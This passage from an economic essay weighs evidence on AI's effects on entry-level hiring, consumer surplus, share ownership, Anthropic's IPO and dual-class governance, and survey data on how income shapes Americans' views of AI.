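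In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, it barely changed. If 40 of every 100 advertisements in such an industry used to be for beginners, 37 to 39 are now. The change is small, but a slowdown that reduced hiring equally at all levels of experience would not have produced it.

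### What else could explain weak hiring?

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand, so they hire less. This hurts young people most because they are the ones looking for jobs. High interest rates, AI, or both could therefore explain the weak hiring of beginners after 2022.

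To separate the effect of AI from that of rising interest rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the jobs most exposed to AI are also the ones that usually suffer when rates rise, and found that they tend not to be. Construction, for instance, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. Among the youngest workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates left this figure almost unchanged.

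The adjustment is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It may miss how the 2022 rises affected a software company that relied on cheap money from investors. The timing is more persuasive, since the gap kept growing for years after rates peaked and began to fall. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that interest rates are not a good explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. The next year may be harder to interpret because, Inquisitr reports, the Federal Reserve will probably raise its rate on 9 December, for the second time since September.

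A second rival explanation is the hiring boom during the pandemic. If technology companies hired too many people in 2021 and then stopped, young programmers would struggle for a while even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without computer occupations, and again without technology firms, and found much the same gap. These results also count against the theory that a change in American tax law caused the gap. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they spent the money, which made programmers more expensive.

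The decline is also larger than a return to normal after the boom would explain. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the first months of the pandemic, and by November 2022 it was back at roughly its earlier level. It then fell by about another 17 points.

Offshoring is harder to measure. If an employee can do a job from home, someone in a lower-wage country can often do it too. Remote work might also hurt beginners, because they learn less without colleagues beside them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at exposed jobs that people mostly can't do from home, such as those of bank tellers and receptionists. Employment of young workers also grew more slowly in those jobs, so offshoring and remote work can't be the whole explanation.

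But in a 2026 study of online professional profiles and job advertisements, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that weak hiring is much less closely linked to AI once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as the payroll data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in the hiring of young people. The two groups also define junior workers differently, Lambert and Schindler by role and Brynjolfsson's group by age. Remote work remains a serious alternative explanation for weak hiring until someone works out why the data sets disagree.

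The pessimists' case weakens most when education is taken into account. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap shrinks to 9. In a second sample, which covers a shorter period, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, too small to distinguish from zero. One interpretation is that something other than AI is hurting young graduates, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland found that graduates have been taking longer to find jobs for decades, since well before AI (summarised in All4Ed, 2026).

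The other interpretation is that the adjustment hides part of AI's effect. AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so it can most affect the occupations that employ the most graduates. Graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates therefore excludes many of the comparisons that would reveal an effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which seems right. On this evidence, exposure to AI could account for the whole gap, half of it, or less.

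The gap may also be smaller nationally than among ADP's customers, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind the least exposed fifth by about 13 percentage points in the payroll data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the difference was only about 2 points, and the true figure could be zero. Other government records show the same general pattern by age and exposure, so the gap is probably real, but 19 percent is a poor guide to its national size. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they describe a pattern and have not shown that AI caused it, though Brynjolfsson told Fortune that it's "not going away".

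### Danish companies that use AI and Danish companies that don't

All of these American studies identify which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. Optimists cite a Danish study that has data on employers' use, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It covers 11 occupations where chatbots should matter early, including software developers, accountants, journalists, teachers and customer support specialists. This is the latest version of a paper previously titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.

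The researchers compared changes over time for workers who used chatbots with changes for similar workers who did not. If both groups' pay rises by 6 percent, the estimated effect is zero, whatever caused the rise. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average change of more than 2 percent in either direction. Even people who used chatbots every day, or reported large time savings, earned no more than they would have otherwise. Nearly 98 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

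AI did change what people did at work. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own versions and trained staff, 93 percent of workers had used them and 19 percent said they saved more than an hour a day. Eighty-five percent of users spent the saved time on other tasks, some of them new, such as checking the AI's output. Andreessen would see this as new work replacing old, but he also expects workers who produce more to earn more, and in Denmark they did not. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some people may overestimate how much time they save or accept the same pay because the work has become easier.

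Humlum and Vestergaard also found that the share of early-career workers was falling in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut back on these workers no more than other workplaces did. The share fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Even on the most pessimistic reading of the estimates, employers who adopted chatbots could account for only about 0.14 points of that, less than a quarter.

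This is the best evidence against blaming AI for weak hiring, but it has gaps. The records end in December 2024, before AI could carry out long programming tasks largely on its own. The comparison also misses anything that affects both kinds of workplace equally. Suppose an insurer that doesn't use AI stops hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer of them in two years, and its rival stops because it already uses AI. Both hire fewer beginners because of AI, but the estimated effect is zero. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes as a possible cause of the decline. The difference between the two kinds of workplace is also smaller than it sounds, since about 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to support chatbots had used them at work anyway.

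Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion with more recent American data. In July 2026 he wrote that the company's economists "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. McCrory found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers in jobs with many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among workers in less exposed jobs.

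McCrory works for a company that benefits if people worry less about its product, although his findings embarrass its chief executive. The main weakness is his measure, unemployment among exposed workers. Official statistics usually assign unemployed people to an occupation by their last job, so a graduate who can't find a first job has no occupation and doesn't count as an exposed worker. If AI mainly stops people from entering exposed occupations, this measure is a poor way to detect the effect. McCrory and Brynjolfsson could therefore both be right about what they measured.

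### Does AI still help the least skilled most?

The study of customer-support agents that Leigh cites, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, gives optimists another reason for hope. The researchers followed about 5,000 agents as a company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, and compared agents who already had it with those still waiting. Novices improved the most, while the best agents improved little. If AI worked like this everywhere, pay might become more equal too.

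Later evidence is mixed, but the Danish study offers some support. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved into a new occupation, especially office support and IT support, which don't require formal qualifications. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. The study found no such effect for teachers or accountants, who need years of training to be hired, which fits the idea that AI supplies knowledge people would otherwise lack. But people often change jobs for higher pay, so AI doesn't account for all 12 points, and the switchers were too few to change average pay.

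Other evidence suggests that experts gain more. McCrory reports that people who know more about a subject succeed more often when they use Claude for it, and recover better from its mistakes. In the American payroll data, employment of workers over 40 grew faster in occupations where people mostly use AI as a helper, with no clear gain for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and complements knowledge gained from experience.

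Both patterns can be true because the tasks differ. A customer-support agent needs a good answer to a short question, and an AI can supply it. Someone who asks an AI to draft a long contract needs enough experience to notice a clause that would ruin the client. As companies give AI longer tasks, the advantage may shift towards experts. But McCrory's explanation depends on AI making mistakes that a person has to catch, and AI has been getting better at long tasks.

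The study of support agents also compared only people who already had the job. It shows that beginners with a job can benefit, but not how many beginners will be hired. A call centre can close the gap between its novices and its experts even while it stops hiring novices. Humlum and Vestergaard count customer support among the occupations where early-career employment in Denmark has fallen, though not because of the employers who adopted chatbots.

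### How the leaders' forecasts stand

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The earliest date, May 2026, has passed and neither has happened. For unemployment to reach 10 percent by the latest date, May 2030, about ten million more Americans would have to be out of work. The closest measure of entry-level job losses is probably the 11 percent fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, which took more than three years and may be partly due to other causes.

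Lichtenberg's headline, that Amodei is wrong, is premature because the forecast has three and a half years left. McCrory predicted only that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year, and both predictions could come true. Amodei has also changed his emphasis more than once. In May 2026 he stressed, as he had when discussing farming, that people can do more of the parts of a job that AI leaves to them. A month later he suggested that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

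Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amodei and Altman had both walked back their predictions about jobs, and that David Sacks, who was about to leave his post as White House AI adviser, had complained of "damage to public trust". Anthropic has since published scenarios close to the old warnings. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) describes one in which this happens within four years. A scenario includes no claim about how likely it is, so it can't turn out wrong in the way a forecast can.

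In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. That time has passed, and radiologists are still in demand, as Acharya pointed out, so a student who took the advice would have given up a good career. Hinton was wrong partly because he assumed that a job disappears when a machine learns its best-known task.

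Optimists' forecasts are harder to check because many have no date. Andreessen wrote in March 2023 that AI could not raise overall unemployment. The rate was about 3.5 percent then and is 4.0 percent now, but nobody has shown that AI caused the increase. Because his claim has no deadline, it could still be proved wrong at any time, however long it holds.

| Forecast | When it falls due | Position in December 2026 |
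|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021 to 2026 | Wrong about the need for radiologists |
| Amodei, May 2025: unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not so far; the rate is 4.0 percent |
| Amodei, May 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not so far; losses are much smaller |
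| Suleyman, early 2026: AI will automate most office tasks | 2027 | Too early to check |
| McCrory, July 2026: AI will not make unemployment noticeably higher | July 2027 | Right so far |
| Khosla, March 2026: AI will be able to do 80 percent of the work in 80 percent of jobs | About 2030 | Too early to check |

The unemployment rate can test Amodei's forecast but not Khosla's, which is about what AI will be able to do, not how much employers will use it. If AI could do most work by 2030 and unemployment were still 4 percent, Khosla would be right about the technology, and workers would have had more time to prepare than Amodei expected.

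## Evidence on ownership, prices and access

People can gain from AI without earning more, either by using it cheaply or by owning part of a company that profits from it. Optimists have good evidence that users already get a great deal for very little money, and pessimists have good evidence that a small number of people own most of the companies. Both can be true, because people can benefit from a product without owning any of the company that sells it.

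### Do innovators keep only 2 percent?

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), Marc Andreessen wrote that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value and the rest goes to society. He took the number from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Schumpeterian profits are the extra profits a company earns from inventing something, beyond the ordinary return on its investment.

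Nordhaus used aggregate figures for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much profits rose when productivity did. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 percent of the saving from an innovation at first, and that this profit then shrinks by about a fifth every year as rivals copy them. At that initial rate, a company that finds a way to make a $10 lamp for $1 less would cut the price by 93 cents and keep 7 cents as profit.

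An invention that saves $100 a year would therefore earn its inventor $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth, while customers keep saving. If each year's savings count for 9 percent less than the previous year's, the invention is worth about $1,100, and the inventor gets about $26 of that, a little over 2 percent. A follow-up paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and again concluded that innovators capture only a minuscule fraction of the value of their innovations.

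If AI were one day worth $10 trillion a year to the world, even 2 percent of that would be $200 billion a year, and a handful of companies might share it. The 2 percent figure is also an average over half a century of inventions, most of which were much easier to copy than an AI model that costs billions of dollars to train.

The biggest problem with applying Nordhaus's estimate to AI is that it covers only the inventor's extra profit. It leaves out the ordinary returns earned by the owners of a warehouse full of chips or the land under it. In the decades Nordhaus studied, most national income went to workers, so when goods got cheaper compared with wages, most people gained. If AI became a general substitute for labour, its inventors could keep 2 percent of the value while most of the income went to other owners. The estimate is good evidence against the fear that AI developers will keep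 everything, but weak evidence about how the remaining 98 percent would be divided between workers and owners.

### The price of a month without AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured consumer surplus from AI. In March 2026 they asked each of about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for one amount of money, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. They calculated from the share who refused each amount that the average user would want $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year.

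Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value at $183 billion by July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the growth since then came from new users.

These sums are far larger than what consumers pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading developers' revenue from consumers worldwide was $14.2 billion in 2025. For every dollar of that revenue, American users alone got about $12 of benefit they did not pay for. An earlier estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), gives a similar ratio for 2024, based on a surplus of $97 billion and American revenue of about $7 billion.

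Users value AI unevenly. The median user would have given it up for $11.48 a month, but 12 percent refused even $500. The researchers capped valuations at $500, so these people contribute about $60 to the average of $124.50. About one user in eight therefore receives roughly half of the estimated benefit.

Their real valuations might be much higher than $500, in which case the total is too low. But the $500 in the survey was imaginary, and imaginary money is easier to refuse. The question was also about being paid to give something up, and people usually ask for more to part with a thing than they would pay to get it.

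The total may also be too high because each person imagined giving up AI alone, while colleagues and competitors kept it. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, and part of the compensation they would want is for the risk of falling behind. If everyone gave up AI together, they might lose very little, like the twenty job applicants who all had an AI coach. The total therefore includes advantages over other people that cancel out when added together.

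The trend is more encouraging for optimists than the total is. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median user valued AI at 52 cents a month. By July 2025 the median was $3.39. The average was 29 times the median at that point, but only 11 times the median by March 2026, as the benefit spread from enthusiasts to ordinary users.

### Free, cheap and downloadable

Only a quarter of the users in that survey had a paid subscription, which supports Andreessen's point that companies would give the public access. Among users, people with higher incomes valued AI only slightly more, and a college degree made no clear difference. Frequency of use mattered most, with regular users having median valuations about $37 a month higher than infrequent ones. But the survey left out people who don't use AI, who still made up 44 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 in late 2025.

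Prices for businesses have also fallen quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared the prices of models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. Processing a million tokens (word fragments) with such a model cost $20 in November 2022 but only 7 cents by October 2024, almost 300 times less. These prices are for a fixed level of ability, and few companies still want a model that is only as capable as those of 2022. A company that always buys the newest model and has it work on a task for hours may see its bill go up.

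Open-weight models push prices down further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. The best of them are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report that found American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. The committee chairmen consider this a security risk, but it is also good evidence that customers can switch if an American developer charges too much.

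A free download is less useful to someone without reliable electricity or a computer powerful enough to run it, which is one reason to be cautious about Khosla's hope that the poorer half of the world will gain most. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI and several universities, found that by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in richer countries used AI in the second half of that year, compared with 14.1 percent in the rest of the world, and that the gap had widened by almost a percentage point in six months.

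These results conflict less than they seem to. If use rises from 1 to 3 percent in a poor country and from 20 to 25 percent in a rich one, use grows much faster in the poor country, but the gap widens from 19 to 22 percentage points. Microsoft also reported that DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot with open weights, was two to four times as popular in Africa as elsewhere, so low prices seem to matter there. None of these figures measure how much people benefit, and a nurse who asks one important question a month may benefit more than a student in California who uses AI all day.

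### Who owns the shares

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1 percent of American households held 50.9 percent of all company shares and mutual funds, worth nearly $33 trillion, while the poorer half held 0.6 percent. These figures come from the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates, as reported in International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026).

Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, reported that the richest 0.1 percent, about 137,000 households, held $16.2 trillion in shares, about a quarter of all the shares that households own. This group's total wealth more than doubled between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent grew by 68 percent. Osmonbekov attributes the difference largely to what each group owns, since the richest 0.1 percent have more than half of their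 assets in shares and funds, while the rest of the top 1 percent have more in houses and retirement accounts.

AI did not create this concentration. The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* series shows that households in the richer half of the population but outside the top tenth owned 17.2 percent of shares in 1989 and 21.2 percent at their peak in 2002. Their share had fallen to about 11 percent by 2019 and was 11.6 percent in early 2026, so most of the decline happened years before ChatGPT. The figures better support pessimists' claim that a boom in AI shares mainly enriches people who were already rich.

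*Oregon's Top 1% Take 58% of Capital Gains* (Megaw, 2026) reports that the value of households' shares rose by $10.7 trillion between April and June 2026. If the gains had followed the ownership figures above, a household in the top 1 percent would have gained about $4 million on average, and one in the poorer half just over $900. The real gap was smaller, because the $10.7 trillion includes shares that people own indirectly, for instance through pension plans, and these are more evenly spread. AI was only one cause of the rise.

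The exact figure for the poorer half deserves little weight. In June the Federal Reserve put its share of the stock market at 1.1 percent for the first quarter, and the 0.6 percent for the second quarter comes from a September update. Millions of people are unlikely to have sold half their shares in three months, so a revision of the data probably explains most of the drop. The share is tiny either way, and the poorer half owns little else. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, puts its share of all wealth at 2.3 percent and notes that the top 1 percent's share is the highest since the series began in 1989.

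Direct ownership of shares is also getting rarer. In 2025 only 19 percent of American families owned shares directly, although the typical holding among them had risen by 83 percent to $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*). ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that rising share prices helped make families headed by people aged 75 and older the wealthiest, while the youngest families became poorer over three years. Employers have also been hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, and whatever the cause, young people have the fewest shares to make up for it.

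### The largest fortunes and the largest profits

Elon Musk became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, when SpaceX, which now includes xAI, went public (The Spokesman-Review's *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* (2026)). His wealth also comes from rockets and cars, so it is a poor measure of how much owners earn from AI alone.

Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in a single quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is a profit margin of 56 percent, and data centres supplied about 93 percent of the revenue. At that rate, Nvidia's annual profit would be $261 billion, more than the estimated consumer surplus of all American AI users.

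This weakens the comparison by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who set the surplus against what consumers pay for AI tools but left out what businesses pay and what the suppliers behind those tools earn. A developer can sell its service at a loss while its chip supplier makes large profits. However, Nvidia sells worldwide, while the $183 billion excludes everyone outside the United States and most of what businesses gain. Much of Nvidia's income also comes from companies spending their investors' money in the hope of future sales, so for now a good part of its shareholders' profit comes from those companies' investors rather than from users.

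Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 was the largest ever. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, and the price rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Buyers got between 5 and 6 percent of the company. Each of the seven co-founders owned about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price.

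None of this money is profit from AI yet. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expected to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market. If investors pay 25 times annual profit for a mature company, Anthropic would need to make $70 billion a year to justify a value of $1.75 trillion. That is a little more than Nvidia makes in a quarter. Investors are betting that Anthropic will eventually earn that much.

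### Owning a company without controlling it

A share normally gives its owner both a claim on profits and a vote, but Anthropic has separated the two. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy.

| Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The public, and the founders as ordinary investors | Yes | Up to 49.9 percent on most matters |
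| A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | None | A single share with 50.1 percent on most matters |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | A single share that elects a majority of the board |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |

The fifth class, E, carries no claim on profits.

The founders together own about a tenth of Anthropic. If they give away 80 percent of their shares as pledged, they will own about 2 percent but still have 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. An investor who bought a tenth of the company on the stock market would get a tenth of any dividends but could not outvote the founders. Anthropic warns in its filing that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A public wealth fund that bought these shares would therefore give citizens an income but no say in how the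 company is run.

The founders' power has limits. Their share elects three directors, while the trust, whose members choose their own successors, picks four, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice and let employees vote on it. Unless most of the founders agree, their share follows the public shareholders' vote, and it disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

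This arrangement should reassure anyone who fears that shareholders will push a company to release a dangerous model, because shareholders can't replace the board. People who worry that a small group will decide how everyone lives with AI have more reason to worry about the votes than about the founders' billions, since giving away the money doesn't change who holds the votes.

### Why both sets of figures can be right

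A hypothetical AI service has 100 million users, who each get $100 a year of benefit beyond what they pay. The company makes a profit of $5 a year per user. Users therefore get $10 billion a year and the owners $500 million, so users receive about 95 percent of the gains. If investors value the company at 30 times its annual profit, it is worth $15 billion, and ten people might own all of it. Optimists can cite the users' large share of the gains, while pessimists can cite how few people own the company.

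The $15 billion also can't be compared directly with the $10 billion to see who gets more. The $15 billion is today's price for all the profits investors expect in future, while the $10 billion is users' benefit for one year.

Owners and users also differ in what they can do with their gains. An owner can sell shares, borrow against them, leave them to a child or spend the proceeds on a political campaign. A user can't do any of that, or pay the rent, with the benefit of a good answer to a medical question. If the claims handler's wage falls from $40 to $15 an hour, she loses $52,000 a year in full-time work, while the median user's benefit from AI tools in March 2026 was about $138 a year.

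But the users' gains can matter as much as the owners'. If AI helps find a drug that saves a child's life, the parents gain more than any shareholder in the company that sells it. Khosla's free doctors would greatly benefit even people who never own a share. The consumer surplus figures support that part of the optimists' case, while the ownership figures support Hawking's fear about who could block sharing.

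### Are competitors eroding the profits?

Users switch between AI tools easily. The average respondent in the March survey used 2.6 of them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued access to AI. These findings, along with the availability of cheap open-weight models, suggest that no developer can raise its prices far without losing customers.

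Anthropic's expected losses fit that picture but don't prove it. A company can lose money because rivals force its prices down, or because it spends everything it earns on training the next model. To tell these apart, an analyst would need to compare what each customer pays with what that customer costs to serve. If investors are partly subsidizing today's free access, as they once subsidized taxi rides, users could also lose some of their consumer surplus when those investors seek a return.

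Nvidia's margins show that competition among AI developers does not eliminate profit for their suppliers. When many companies compete to sell AI and all need the same scarce chips, the chip maker can charge more. Owners of scarce land or minerals could do the same.

Investors became less confident in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Anthropic's shares dropped below $83 within a week of the offering, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above the offering price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Each founder's stake was then worth about $29 billion, about $9 billion more than at the offering.

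Swings like these are a reason not to treat paper fortunes as fixed. The sell-off did not make AI tools any less useful, but the Federal Reserve figures above predate it, so the top 1 percent may since have lost some of its share of wealth. That would make the country look more equal without making anyone else better off.

### What nobody can yet measure

The household accounts don't show who owns AI companies. Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that the Federal Reserve assumes every wealth group holds the same mix of shares. If Nvidia makes up a larger part of the richest households' shares than of other households', the accounts understate the richest households' gains from AI. The accounts also track groups rather than individual families, so they don't show how often someone who joined a small AI company in 2021, for example, has since replaced somebody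 else in the top 0.1 percent.

The surveys of AI users by Brynjolfsson and colleagues cover only Americans, and adoption figures for poorer countries show how many people use AI but not how much value they get from it. Surveying the same households about their wages, shares and use of AI would help show whether the people who gain as users are the ones who lose as workers, which can't be determined from averages.

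The largest gap in the evidence is that there is no good estimate of how companies as a whole divide the money they save with AI. An insurer, for example, can use its savings to lower premiums, raise pay or reward its shareholders. The consumer surveys miss lower premiums almost entirely, because a customer who would accept $11 to give up chatbots may not know that AI handled their insurance claim.

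## Whether wealth and occupation explain the views

The richest 1 percent of American households own about half of all company shares, so when technology leaders promise a utopia, listeners may suspect that it will mainly benefit the leaders themselves. A broader form of this suspicion is that people's views of AI's future reflect their class position, measured by wealth, source of income and occupation. American surveys partly support this idea, since AI experts and people with high incomes are more hopeful about AI than everyone else. But class position is a poor guide to the leaders' own views, because some of the people who have made the most money from AI also give the gravest warnings about it.

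### Accusations in every direction

Vinod Khosla suspects that the pessimists' views reflect their own comfort. In his essay for Khosla Ventures, he complains that most of them are "pontificating from their ivory towers" while other people struggle, including the 40 percent of Americans who, he says, couldn't cover an unexpected $400 expense and the 100 million who lack proper primary care. A professor who can see a doctor whenever she likes has little to gain from a free AI doctor, so on Khosla's account she notices mainly the dangers.

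In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen argues that some people calling for AI regulation stand to profit from it. He borrows a comparison with Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers got rich from the ban. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are company heads who would earn more if regulation kept out new competitors.

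Other critics, many of them on the left, think talk of doom sells AI as well as talk of utopia does, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Some of them reject both stories. *The Stories We Govern By*, by Oldenburg and Papyshev, compares texts by Andreessen, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (where Yudkowsky and Soares work) and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on harms that AI already does to marginalised people. In Andreessen's story, entrepreneurs drive progress and everyone eventually gains, while in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's story nearly everyone loses. The Distributed AI Research Institute treats neither future as inevitable and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

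Khosla and his critics on the left accuse opposite camps of much the same thing, being too comfortable to see what AI means for everyone else. At most one of them can be right about how comfort influences people's views.

### How money could shape a forecast

A founder whose fortune is in AI shares may expect a wonderful future because of her financial interest. Optimism helps the share price, and most people like to believe that the source of their income does good. Or she may be optimistic because AI can't easily hurt her. If it took her job, she could live on her savings, so she can focus on benefits such as cures for cancer, while a claims handler has to worry about paying the rent. She may also have been an optimist at 19 and chosen to work in AI for that reason, in which case her work did not cause her optimism.

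These explanations lead to different predictions. If financial interest matters, people's views should change after they acquire shares. If protection from harm matters, a retired dentist with a good pension and no AI shares should be about as optimistic about AI as the founder. If selection matters, people who go into the industry should hold its typical views before they earn any money there. A single survey can rarely tell these explanations apart, because people who own AI shares also tend to have savings and be enthusiastic about AI.

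### Experts are more hopeful than the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys from the second half of 2024, one of 5,410 American adults and one of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. The experts were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (76 percent, compared with 24 percent of the public) and less likely to expect it to harm them (15 percent, compared with 43 percent).

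Pew's experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences rather than technology leaders. The sample could therefore include an assistant professor but not a billionaire who had only invested in AI. The results also represent only the experts who answered. They may provide some evidence of how occupation affects people's views, but very little about the effect of wealth.

The experts' answers about themselves aren't necessarily biased. Someone who builds AI for a living will probably gain more from it than a cashier, so both can be right. Answers about medical care are a better test, because an AI researcher gets ill like anyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) highlights that, in the same Pew data, 84 percent of experts expected AI to improve medical care, compared with 44 percent of the public. The experts may know more about what AI can do with a scan, or they may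 have better health insurance and be more confident of getting the new treatments, but the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Simple loyalty to their industry is a less likely explanation, because the experts were pessimistic about some of AI's effects. Only 11 percent expected AI to be good for elections, about the same as the public's 9 percent, and 70 percent were highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information. Sixty-two percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 percent of the public.

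The experts also disagreed among themselves. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36 percent of the women, although both worked in the same field. Sixty percent of university experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. Financial interest could explain this difference, but so could selection, since a researcher who distrusts companies is more likely to stay at a university.

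### Richer Americans are more excited but almost as worried

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results of a March 2026 poll of 1,397 American adults, who were asked in separate questions how excited and how concerned they were about AI.

| Household income | Very or somewhat excited | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 29% | 79% |
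| $50,000 to $100,000 | 35% | 84% |
| $100,000 to $200,000 | 36% | 83% |
| Over $200,000 | 52% | 76% |

Among Americans, excitement about AI rises with income, with most of the increase in the top group, but concern hardly changes. The figures for the top group are the least reliable, because a poll of this size includes relatively few people with such high incomes.

The gap was wider when people had to choose between good and harm. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 60 percent of people in households with more than $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, while 59 percent of those in households with less than $50,000 expected more harm than good. This is the strongest American evidence for the class explanation, and it counts against Khosla, because the people he says the pessimists ignore are mostly pessimists themselves. They could still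 be mistaken about what would help them. Americans were more open to AI in health care, his favourite example. In 2026, 43 percent expected it to do more good than harm there, and 45 percent expected the reverse.

The link between income and views of AI may partly reflect other differences between income groups. In the 2026 poll, 61 percent of the richest group said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 42 percent of the poorest. People who said they knew a great deal were far more excited than people who knew hardly anything, but they were also more worried, and half of them were very concerned. Politics also matters. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 54 percent of voters in households with $100,000 or more and 53 percent of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43 percent of all voters.

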